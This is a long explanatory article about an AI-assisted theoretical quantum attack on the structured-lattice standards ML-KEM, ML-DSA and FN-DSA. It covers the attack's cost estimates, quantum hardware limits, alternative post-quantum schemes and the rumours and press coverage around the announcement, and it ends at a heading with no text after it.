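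The argument from a fixed n does not help FN-DSA (Falcon), because its n rises from 512 at the lower security level to 1,024 at the higher one, while the rank of its lattice stays at 2. Its designers raised security by widening the blocks, and the new attack gains most from wider blocks. CIRG's floor doesn't cover FN-DSA either, because the panel named only ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.

FN-DSA therefore has less direct evidence in its favour. Ryan argues that its degrees, 512 and 1,024, are like 256 in being much smaller than those at which the attack would become useful. He recommends no immediate action for people who deploy it, but he says cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all three schemes. The question affects few users for now because software libraries are only beginning to support FN-DSA. Ryan has also seen it and ML-DSA in fewer protocols than ML-KEM.

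### Cheaper attacks that are still out of reach

CIRG gives no figure for the earlier attacks, but the refined estimate for ML-KEM-512 in the Japanese CRYPTREC evaluation was about 2^140 operations. Even if the new attack took only 2^1000 operations, that would be 2^860 times as many as the older method.

The CRYPTREC estimate is in ordinary gates, while CIRG's is in quantum operations. CIRG points out that large-scale quantum computation takes far more resources than classical computation of comparable scale, so converting both estimates to a common unit would widen the gap. The CRYPTREC estimate also leaves out the work of moving data in and out of an enormous memory, which could add a good deal to the work the older attack requires, but nothing close to a factor of 2^860.

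Even trying every possibility would take less computation than the new attack. In ML-KEM, Bob starts from a random 256-bit value, which together with Alice's public key determines everything he sends. An eavesdropper could run Bob's algorithm on each of the 2^256 values until one produces the ciphertext he sent. Nobody could finish this search, but it would take less than 1/2^700 of the computation that CIRG's floor implies for Anthropic's attack.

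An attacker with a quantum computer large enough to run the new algorithm would do better to use it for something else. A scheme's security depends on the most efficient attack against it, so cryptographers' estimates for ML-KEM and ML-DSA from before November still apply.

The standards are also not broken under cryptographers' strict definition, which sets a bar that Martin describes as "infamously low". To break ML-KEM-512 in that sense, an attack would have to use fewer computational resources than searching for an AES-128 key, and Anthropic's attack uses far more.

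Aaronson was also reassured that systems apparently don't use these lattice schemes alone. Martin likewise reports that ML-KEM typically runs alongside an older algorithm that keeps the connection secure against today's computers. This helps if someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit, but it does little against a quantum attack. The older algorithm is usually an elliptic-curve scheme, and Trail of Bits puts the best quantum attacks on elliptic curves at roughly 2^20 operations, or about a million. Any machine that could run Anthropic's algorithm would break the elliptic-curve scheme almost immediately. Security against this attack therefore depends on ML-KEM alone, which would take more than 2^1000 operations to break this way.

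### A floor under one algorithm

CIRG's estimate is strong evidence that this attack fails at the sizes in use, but it does not rule out a better attack. The estimate is a lower bound on the work needed by one algorithm, in the most efficient form that CIRG could find with the help of AI models. A lower bound on the difficulty of breaking ML-KEM would have to hold for every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

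No public-key scheme has such a proof. Proving that one stays hard to break as its keys grow would settle the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Cryptographers rely instead on reductions and on the record of failed attacks.

The older attacks have been studied for much longer than the new one. Many researchers have spent years trying to lower the sieving estimate of 2^140, while CIRG had at most two weeks with Anthropic's drafts. Trail of Bits describes the sieving approach as well understood and unlikely to become practical, but says it is unclear whether the new approach can become practical. The older estimate is therefore a better guide to the future than the new one of more than 2^1000, even though 2^140 is much smaller.

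Ryan thinks it will take weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards. He warns that organisations that rush to change their keys or encryption settings in the meantime are more likely to expose data through a mistake than if they keep the current ones.

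## The quantum computer the attack would need

Press reports often gave the simpler reason that Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer bigger than any that exists. Martin called code-breaking quantum computers "a technology of the future", and Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) pointed out that today's machines cannot break existing encryption. Both statements are true, but they also apply to attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, which governments and companies are replacing because they expect large enough quantum computers to be built. The lack of such a computer today is therefore not enough to make ML-KEM safe.

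### Quantum hardware in late 2026

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms. Errors are frequent in these physical qubits, and estimates for future machines commonly use an error rate of one in a thousand operations. Long computations therefore need logical qubits, each of which stores its information across many physical qubits so that the machine can correct errors before they ruin the result.

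*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, reports that the largest quantum computers have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and that demonstrations have used between tens and about a hundred logical qubits. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but have done fault-tolerant processing on no more than 500, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026).

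A quantum computer's qubit count gives little idea of how long it can compute before errors swamp the result. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured this by running random computations of increasing size and recording the largest in which about 61% of the ideal signal survived. Google's Willow chip reached 216 operations, IBM's ibm_boston 204 and Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 trapped ions, 1,504. With logical qubits, Helios reached only 40, at about five operations a second, though the team had chosen the error-correcting code for its simplicity. On the same scale, factoring a 2048-bit RSA number takes about 250 million operations. If physical qubits kept improving at their recent pace, they would not reach that level until between 2050 and 2070, which is why the field is working on error correction.

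Error correction has improved quickly this year. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), researchers using Helios reduced the error rate to about 7 in 100,000 per two-qubit operation on logical qubits. An attack on RSA needs rates nearer one in a billion. In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition*, Nelson and Landahl (2026) used the same machine for error-protected addition. They added numbers of up to five bits, or at most 31, and protection improved the results only for numbers of up to three bits.

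Longer computations are possible if the operators throw away the runs that go wrong. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced one with 70 data qubits and 2,415 two-qubit gates. Their paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), reports a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect. Other researchers soon calculated the same output probabilities on ordinary computers, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026).

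### Why one quantum operation costs so much

Most of the work in quantum attacks on RSA and elliptic curves goes into Toffoli gates, each of which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. An ordinary chip does the equivalent with a few transistors in less than a billionth of a second.

An error-corrected quantum computer has to prepare about four special quantum states, called T states, for each Toffoli gate. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that one good T state takes 50,000 qubit-rounds, for example 1,000 physical qubits running for 50 rounds of error correction. The machine then has to make a measurement and wait for its control system to interpret the result before continuing. With superconducting qubits the wait is about 10 microseconds, and the team adds 50% for overhead. A machine with nearly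 half a million physical qubits would therefore perform about 67,000 Toffoli gates a second, while one laptop core performs billions of simple operations a second. Elementary operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting qubits.

The control system is itself a large computer. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), written by a team from the US national laboratories, expects a large quantum machine to need up to 50 petaflops of classical computing (5 × 10^16 calculations a second) for jobs such as working out which errors have occurred. It expects the logical qubits to run at under 100,000 steps a second. At those two limits, the classical computers would do 500 billion calculations for every step the quantum computer takes.

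### What it takes to break RSA and elliptic curves

In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and a co-author estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to under a million qubits and under a week, without assuming better hardware. The latest refinement, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), keeps the machine about the same size but halves the number of Toffoli gates.

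Babbush and colleagues found two quantum circuit designs for attacking the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin, one with fewer qubits and one with fewer gates. They thought the details too dangerous to publish, so they released a zero-knowledge proof that lets others verify the gate count without seeing the circuit. Dan Boneh, a co-author, is also a member of CIRG.

| Target and year of estimate | Logical qubits | Operations | Physical qubits | Time |
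|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, 2025 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion Toffoli gates (2^32.6) | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048, 2026 | 1,450 | 2.99 billion Toffoli gates (2^31.5) | under 1 million | 2.7 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve, 2026 | 1,200 | 90 million Toffoli gates (2^26.4) | under 500,000 | 23 minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve, 2026 | 1,450 | 70 million Toffoli gates (2^26.1) | under 500,000 | 18 minutes |
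| ML-KEM-512 with Anthropic's attack, 2026 | no figure | far more than 2^1000 quantum operations | no figure | no figure |

Some estimates are lower still. Sharma and Lau estimate that breaking RSA-2048 with 2,998 logical qubits would take 0.83 billion Toffoli gates, though one extra run of the circuit would raise that to just over a billion. For the elliptic curve, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later estimate of 24.9 to 28.2 million gates. That is roughly 25 times Trail of Bits' round figure of 2^20 operations, but the difference hardly matters compared with 2^1000.

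The number of physical qubits could also fall substantially if engineers can build more demanding hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a machine that would factor RSA-2048 in a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that it needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its error-correcting codes still lack efficient decoders. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowers the estimate to about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but assumes a type of qubit that never suffers one of the two basic kinds of error.

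All these machines are far larger than anything in a laboratory today, but engineers can list the parts needed to build them. CIRG was referring to this difference when it wrote that existing systems "can be broken with far fewer quantum resources" than the new attack requires. The attack on ML-KEM-512 needs at least 2^968 times as many operations as breaking RSA-2048 does under the 2026 estimate. CIRG did not specify which quantum operations it counted, but no reasonable choice would close a gap of that size.

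### How far 2^1000 is from any possible machine

A quantum computer that performed 10^12 operations a second would finish the 3 billion operations needed to break RSA-2048 in three thousandths of a second. Such a computer would be about 15 million times faster than the superconducting machine that Babbush and colleagues describe.

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10^17 seconds. In that time, the imaginary machine would complete 4.35 × 10^29 operations, or about 2^98. If there were 10^80 such machines, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, they would complete about 2^364 operations in total. They would have to repeat this 2^636 times to reach 2^1000.

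Faster machines would not help much. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, is the shortest interval with a clear meaning in current physics. If each of the 10^80 machines performed one operation every Planck time, they would still perform only about 2^468 operations in total.

The older attack on ML-KEM-512 needs far fewer operations, about 2^140. About three trillion of the imaginary machines could finish it in the age of the universe. That attack runs on ordinary computers, so ML-KEM's resistance to it never depended on a lack of quantum computers.

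### "Larger than the Earth"

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said the attack matters only in a world with "quantum computers larger than the Earth or more". He was explaining why nobody should panic about the encryption that protects systems such as banking. According to Inquisitr, he made the remark to the US broadcaster NPR, which published it on 30 November, the day the papers came out.

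The remark is about the machine's physical size. Inquisitr's report gives no calculation behind it, and CIRG's statement doesn't give a number of qubits. The remark works better as an illustration than as an estimate, because an Earth-sized computer would be far too small. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms. If each were one of the imaginary machines above, together they would complete about 2^265 operations in the age of the universe.

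Inquisitr adds that the computer would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains. This follows from the number of operations only if the attacker wants an answer in a reasonable time, since a small computer can perform any number of operations if it runs for long enough. Finishing 2^1000 operations within the age of the universe would take about 10^271 machines, each performing 10^12 operations a second.

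Vaikuntanathan's comparison implies that improvements in quantum hardware will not make the attack practical, because nobody is ever going to build a computer the size of a planet.

### Data recorded today

Suppose Anthropic's attack needed only 3 billion operations against ML-KEM, about as many as the attack on RSA. Nobody could run it this year, but an eavesdropper could already record the public key, the ciphertext and the encrypted traffic that follows, and keep them until a large enough quantum computer existed. The eavesdropper would then work out the shared secret and decrypt the traffic. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Martin reports that officials take the danger seriously because some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypted it ten years from now.

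By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed too early if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace its encryption exceed the years until a code-breaking machine exists. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems could not keep all of them secret long enough if the machine were less than 25 years away. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, use Mosca's reasoning to urge a prompt move to post-quantum cryptography, though all of them have ties to a company that sells it.

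The wait may be much shorter than 25 years. Bennink and colleagues want the US Department of Energy to have a machine by 2028 with at least 100 logical qubits that can perform 10,000 to 100,000 hard operations, such as Toffoli gates. They then foresee machines with 1,000 to 10,000 logical qubits and 1 to 10 billion hard operations, and expect the technology to mature in the early to mid-2030s. They are interested in chemistry and physics, but a machine of that size could also run the circuits for RSA-2048. If it could also break ML-KEM, traffic sent today would already be at risk, even though the hardware doesn't exist yet.

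Recording an ML-DSA signature today, by contrast, helps a forger later only if someone still trusts the key then. The risk is greatest for keys that manufacturers build into devices to check software updates, because those keys can stay in use for more than a decade.

The number of operations the attack needs is therefore a much better reason for calm than the state of quantum hardware. It protects recorded traffic as well as live traffic, and would still do so if large quantum computers arrived tomorrow. But that number applies only to the current algorithm, and an eavesdropper who stores traffic can wait for better algorithms as well as better machines. Between 2017 and 2026, better circuit design alone cut the estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography from 230 billion Toffoli gates to about 25 million. A similar reduction, by a factor of roughly 2^13, would make little difference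 to a count of 2^1000.

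## The case for less long-term trust in structured lattices

Although ML-KEM and ML-DSA withstand the attack at their current sizes, Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while calling it a "limited signal". Others disagreed about how much the result meant. Otto wrote that the research weakened the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all".

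Otto wrote about the keys people use today. Aaronson wrote about asymptotic cost before the paper came out, and his conclusion holds only if the number of blocks stays fixed.

People who share his worry can accept CIRG's estimate of more than 2^1000 operations, because it covers only the current algorithm and some secrets must be kept for decades. Cryptographers judge how likely a much better attack is from broad beliefs about which kinds of mathematics attackers can exploit. One such belief was that the repeating pattern in a structured lattice weakens security little or not at all.

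### New evidence about the repeating pattern

Kyber's designers wrote that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure, so they estimated Kyber's security as if the lattice had no such structure. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a persistent critic of this reasoning, quotes the passage in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026).

Anthropic's theorem shows that a quantum computer can break a structured lattice more easily than an unstructured one of similar size when the blocks are very wide. CIRG attributes the speed-up to "the kind of algebraic structure used in these standards". The comparison covers only known attacks, so a later algorithm might break both kinds of lattice, but for now the structure gives a quantum attacker a large advantage in the limit.

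Ogilvie (2026) had already reported a smaller advantage in February, in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*. Shifting the pattern and changing a sign turns one set of equations into another with the same coefficients and errors of the same size, so an attacker can do the computationally heavy preparation once and reuse it on many versions of the problem. This reduces the work of attacking ML-KEM by 2 to 3 bits, or a factor of four to eight, and the work of attacking some schemes for homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, by up to 15 bits.

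Together, Ogilvie's saving and Anthropic's theorem make it hard to argue that the lattices' structure doesn't weaken security, although neither leads to a practical attack on ML-KEM.

Cryptographers also had less evidence about quantum attacks than about attacks with classical computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this point in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), after the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices that turned out not to work. Schneier sided with Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and argued that decades of failed classical attacks were little evidence about quantum ones. Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme from lattices, replied in effect that an attack that does not work changes nothing. That reply does not apply to Anthropic's algorithm, which has a machine-checked proof.

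The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July also concerned module lattices, but it is weaker evidence about ML-KEM than it may seem, because HAWK relies on a problem that ML-KEM does not depend on. Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem, which is roughly the task of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another.

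### What the structure buys

Designers accepted the structure because it makes keys much smaller. An ML-KEM-512 public key is 800 bytes, made up of 512 numbers of 12 bits each and a 32-byte seed. The public key for FrodoKEM-640, the smallest version of the best-known unstructured scheme, is 9,616 bytes, made up of 640 × 8 numbers of 15 bits each and a 16-byte seed. The public key and ciphertext that the two parties exchange total 1,568 bytes with ML-KEM-512 and 19,368 with FrodoKEM-640, about twelve times as many.

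The ring structure also saves computation. Multiplying a 256-wide block by a column of 256 numbers ordinarily takes 65,536 small multiplications, but the fast method that ML-KEM's ring allows takes roughly 2,700.

When NIST chose its lattice schemes in 2022, Aaronson asked people "why dance on the ledge?", meaning why not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to admit a clever algorithm. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. An extra 18 kilobytes matters little to a browser loading a two-megabyte web page, but it is a more serious burden for a server that opens millions of short connections or a small device with a slow radio link. Designers who wanted one scheme for all these uses had good reason to prefer ML-KEM, provided its structure was safe.

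Cryptographers also had theoretical arguments for the safety of Module-LWE. *Hardness of M-LWE with General Distributions and Applications to Leaky Variants*, by Boudgoust, Jeudy and colleagues, describes it as "an attractive trade-off" between efficiency and strong guarantees, some of which follow directly from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems.

### Bernstein's warnings and the replies

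Bernstein has criticised the structure since at least February 2014, when he pointed out weaknesses in ideal lattices, which have a single block. Two years earlier, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev had claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for Ring-LWE, assuming that problems on ideal lattices are hard in the worst case. Quantum attacks have since badly damaged that assumption, and Bernstein thinks no expert would now rely on it. He adds that Ring-LWE may still be strong, but that ideal lattices are a poor argument for its security.

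Kyber's designers responded to the early attacks by using several blocks. In 2017 they wrote that this gave the lattice "somewhat reduced structure". In June 2026, Bernstein asked whether using several blocks would keep stopping such attacks or would fail like earlier supposed barriers. Five months later, Anthropic's theorem established an attack that works for any fixed number of blocks. Using more blocks still helps, because the attack's running time rises steeply with the number of blocks, but it gives less protection than Kyber's designers had hoped.

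Albrecht and Deo (2017) had already given a reason to doubt that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are sharply separated. They proved that the two problems are equivalent up to a polynomial amount of extra work, if the modulus and the errors are allowed to change. Because of those changes, an attack on Ring-LWE does not automatically break ML-KEM.

Bernstein and his colleagues on the NTRU Prime team had proposed a compromise. They kept a structured lattice, which allows small keys, but replaced the rule x^n = −1 with x^p = x + 1, where p is a prime such as 761. The new ring lacks many of the symmetries of the power-of-two rings, and the team argued that removing them would slow the system only slightly. NIST kept NTRU Prime as an alternate in its third round but did not choose it. CIRG's formula for the new attack covers only power-of-two rings, which is consistent with the team's warning but does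 not prove that NTRU Prime is safer, since someone might extend the method to other rings.

Defenders of ML-KEM had two main replies, both in a message Bernstein quotes from a June dispute over internet standards. Its writer said that no known attack used the structure of ML-KEM's lattices to beat general methods at the sizes in use, and that Module-LWE had a proof linking random problems to the hardest ones. Bernstein answered the first point with Ogilvie's paper, though a defender could fairly reply that a factor of eight is too small to matter.

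His answer to the second, that the proof applies only to much larger lattices, is harder to dismiss. The most careful version of the proof, Joel Gärtner's from 2023, needs a dimension well above 10,000 even for the simpler, unstructured case, while ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024 by Bernstein's count.

A proof shows that Module-LWE is hard if certain problems on module lattices are hard in the worst case. By Anthropic's theorem, the new algorithm solves such problems in quasi-polynomial time when the number of blocks is fixed. Where its approximate solutions are good enough to contradict the proof's assumption, the proof gives little assurance against a quantum attacker. ML-KEM could still be secure, but the evidence for that would be mainly that attempts to break it have failed.

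### Alternatives in late 2026

| Scheme | Use | Basis | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | Key agreement | Module lattice | 800 | 768 | NIST standard |
| FrodoKEM-640 | Key agreement | Unstructured lattice | 9,616 | 9,752 | ISO standard |
| HQC, smallest version | Key agreement | Error-correcting code | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | NIST standard in preparation |
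| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | Module lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | NIST standard |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Signatures | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 | NIST standard |

FrodoKEM is the most direct alternative for someone who trusts lattices but not the added structure, and Glabush, Longa and colleagues (2025) present it that way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standardised it in June 2026, according to *Security Considerations for FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recommends its two larger versions for long-term confidentiality, and according to FrodoKEM's website, the EU's cybersecurity agency also recommends it. France's agency accepts FrodoKEM's slower performance in exchange for avoiding structure, according to wolfSSL, which sells software that supports it.

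The three other papers Anthropic released give some further support to schemes of this kind. Peikert, a CIRG member who helped develop the theory of Ring-LWE, is also one of FrodoKEM's designers, so the experts do not divide neatly by which approach they have an interest in.

Unstructured lattices have had setbacks too. Bernstein points to a 2010 proposal that estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional scheme would take about 2^150 operations. A long series of improved attacks, each saving a few bits, brought the actual number far below that, so FrodoKEM uses much larger dimensions. Bernstein also showed that if 2^40 ciphertexts are sent to a single FrodoKEM-640 key, a large attack that is feasible today would decrypt one of them. The designers renamed that version "ephemeral" and now require users to replace its keys after a fairly small number of uses, such as 2^8, but the standard version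 has no such limit.

HQC doesn't use lattices. It hides a message by flipping bits in a long string. The private key removes enough of these errors for an error-correcting code, like those that repair damaged data on a disc, to fix the rest. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup in case quantum computers could one day break ML-KEM, which remains its recommended choice. NIST expected to publish a draft standard within about a year, but its transition report of October 2026 still listed the standard as under development, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

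HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) has a repeating pattern too. Each row of a block in its code is the row above shifted by one place, which keeps its keys small. Anthropic's theorem is about lattices and does not cover quasi-cyclic codes. Still, HQC protects users better against a failure of lattices than against the general risk that structure helps attackers. Classic McEliece, an older code-based scheme that Germany also recommends, has no such repeating blocks, but its public keys start at about 261,000 bytes.

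Signatures already have a finished alternative to lattices, SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. A hash function turns any input into a short, unpredictable string. In the simplest version of a hash-based signature, the signer picks two secret numbers and publishes the hash of each, then later reveals the first number to answer yes or the second to answer no. Anyone can check the revealed number against its hash, but a forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash. Each pair works only once, so SLH-DSA links a vast number of small keys in trees of hashes. Every signature must include many revealed values and the hashes that connect them to the public key.

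SLH-DSA signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. US agencies may use SLH-DSA in place of ML-DSA, as Bureaucracy Times reports, but the National Security Agency does not approve it for national security systems. Those systems can use other hash-based schemes to sign software and firmware.

### How far confidence should fall

The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson argued for a diversity of cryptographic methods in his Newsweek essay *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). He sees no immediate threat and does not want lattices abandoned overnight, but he prefers hash-based cryptography because lattices contain patterns and "AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns". Ben-Sasson helped invent STARK, a hash-based proof system, and runs StarkWare, a company built on it.

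His conclusion is stronger than this argument for it. Every lattice is a regular grid, including the unstructured ones for which Anthropic found no better attack. Cryptographers already knew about the extra pattern in ML-KEM because its designers put it there, and Claude found a new quantum method for exploiting it. Hash functions can replace lattices only for signatures, because nobody knows how to build practical key agreement from hash functions alone. Discovering an attack late does the most damage in key agreement, because attackers can use it to decrypt traffic they have already recorded.

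Anthropic still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available", and Ryan writes that they have solid foundations. Both views are compatible with lower long-term confidence, because a scheme can lose some of its supporting evidence and remain the best choice for most users. Among the alternatives, RSA and elliptic curves will fall to far smaller quantum computers, HQC is unfinished, and FrodoKEM needs about twelve times as much data as ML-KEM.

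The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reached a similar view in a report of 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026). The firm left its security estimates unchanged for both standards and for the lattice version of Jolt, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. It still urged NIST to quickly offer an unstructured-lattice option for key agreement. It said that breaking the lattice problem decades from now would expose the contents of recorded ciphertexts, but not the secrets behind stored proofs from the planned private version of Jolt. As of its October report, NIST planned no key-agreement backup other than HQC.

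## The charge that the public alarm was needless

In the two weeks before Anthropic published its papers, rumours spread online that an AI company had broken RSA, the older scheme that still secures much of the internet. The papers were about lattices and did not affect RSA, and critics accused Anthropic of frightening the public over nothing. The rumours could have done harm even if Anthropic was right to publish, but critics tend to treat the rumours and the publication as a single offence.

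### From the first drafts to the papers

Anthropic sent its drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and Martin says the rumours started at about the same time. The rumours were easy to believe because AI companies were settling famous problems every few days. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote about both proofs the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

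In a comment under that post, Aaronson mentioned hearing many rumours that one or both companies were "sitting on Factoring in P", meaning a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time, which could break RSA without a quantum computer. By 25 November he had qualified the remark, according to The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026), which found no public confirmation that either company had such an algorithm. Five days later, Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quoted the remark without the qualification.

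BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) suggested six AI-generated papers from Google Research as another origin for the story. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency security firm Ledger, explained that these papers only prove how long an existing factoring method, the Number Field Sieve, takes to run. Earlier estimates had relied on unproven assumptions. The proof doesn't make the method faster, so it gives no reason to change recommended RSA key lengths. Google's papers can't explain the whole rumour, because Aaronson had been hearing about OpenAI and Anthropic.

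*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Nature ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The next day Aaronson published a much more careful account, *Every call*, written as an imaginary phone call from a financial newsletter. He said he had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result that posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of dangerous breaks, but had no specific information about them. He still took them seriously, because earlier rumours about the labs' mathematics had proved correct and because he thought it would take astonishing luck for every current protocol to survive the new AI mathematicians.

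The Guardian's report appeared on Saturday 28 November. According to Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, it described rumours of significant findings at AI labs and noted that no company had confirmed them. A day later, in his article on the papers, Otto wrote that the Guardian had reported labs "were sitting on significant cryptography findings". He left out the word "rumours", which made the story sound confirmed.

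Others tried to calm people down that Saturday. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) gave a reason to suspect that the labs were not hiding encryption breakthroughs.

Otto reported on Sunday 29 November that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced CIRG on X. The group's website listed its members and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Many people took the sudden appearance of an emergency panel as a sign of disaster. Weis then wrote that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that nobody should read his post as an announcement. Anthropic did not respond when Otto's publication, CyberScoop, asked about the group and the rumours.

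The subject of the main paper leaked on Monday 30 November. Aaronson explained that day that Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who knew about the result in advance, had posted a hash of the paper's title. The hash would let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it beforehand, but anyone could hash a guess and see whether it matched. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched. That title was about lattices.

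Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that WIRED and Reuters had also suspected the announcement would concern post-quantum encryption. Kobeissi, who had seen a copy, posted that the result was "very significant" but did not concern RSA. The RSA story had spread widely by then. Elon Musk was among those who repeated it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026). Anthropic published the papers that evening.

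### What the rumours got right

Nobody has published a method that breaks RSA at the key sizes in use. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, which the campaign group posted on 1 December, calls the RSA rumours unfounded. It acknowledges that AI has helped factor two smaller RSA numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, but attributes this to brute force, which it describes as trying all or some of the possible combinations.

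That description is too loose. Dividing an 896-bit number by every candidate up to its square root would take about 2^448 divisions, more than any computer could perform. Factoring records depend on much faster methods, such as the Number Field Sieve. Privacy International is still right that the records reveal no new weakness in RSA, because the work those methods need grows steeply with key length. It suggests responding to faster factoring of this kind by moving from 2048-bit to 4096-bit keys, but that would help far less against the polynomial-time method in the rumours.

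The broader suspicion that AI companies had important unpublished cryptographic results was correct. Anthropic had the lattice papers, and in early December US officials referred to separate, still unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. Pearl wrote on 30 November that "we now know where the rumors were coming from", which assumes that the lattice papers account for all of them. Three days earlier, Aaronson had more carefully distinguished the theoretical result he knew about from the rumours he could not confirm.

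### How the press described the finding

Most coverage was reassuring once the papers were out. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said three independent researchers had confirmed the result, and that the attack posed no immediate risk and might never be usable. Jungco (2026) reported in eSecurity Planet's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* that the current NIST standards hold. Several outlets were less precise than Anthropic or CIRG.

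| Report | What it told readers | What the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, 30 November | The attack could theoretically work against "lattice-based encryption" | It works on certain structured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured schemes |
| Otto in CyberScoop, 30 November | CIRG calculated the cost at no less than a 302-digit number | CIRG gave that number for scale and put the real cost far above it |
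| Pearl in Gizmodo, 30 November | The result is a "nothingburger" because the necessary computers don't exist | The attack needs far more computation than methods already known |
| Martin in The Record, 1 December | Three papers support the security of "such lattice-based encryption systems" | They support unstructured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA do not use |
| Tangermann in Futurism, 1 December | Quantum computers are "still entirely hypothetical" | Small ones exist, but none can break encryption in use |
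| Information Age, 3 December | Claude "has cracked" the two standards | Anthropic said the method is far slower than existing ones on real keys |

NPR and Information Age made the attack sound broader or more successful than it is, while Martin's wording understates it. Information Age did go on to report Anthropic's qualifications in detail.

Pearl was right about today's risk, but the reasoning was incomplete. The article cites an anonymous source who thinks the computers may be impossible to build, but it does not give the number of operations the attack needs or mention that older attacks take less computation. It also quotes Peikert, the lattice specialist on CIRG, who called the result "uncomfortable, largely new territory for cryptography", which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

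Tangermann, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Ryan believes nobody can check the weaknesses without a suitable quantum computer. Running the attack would require such a computer, but the Lean proofs show that the mathematics can be checked without one.

Martin wrote that the number of operations would far exceed the number of atoms in the universe, even if each atom contained its own universe. He was right, because there would still be only about 10^160 atoms.

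### The case against Anthropic

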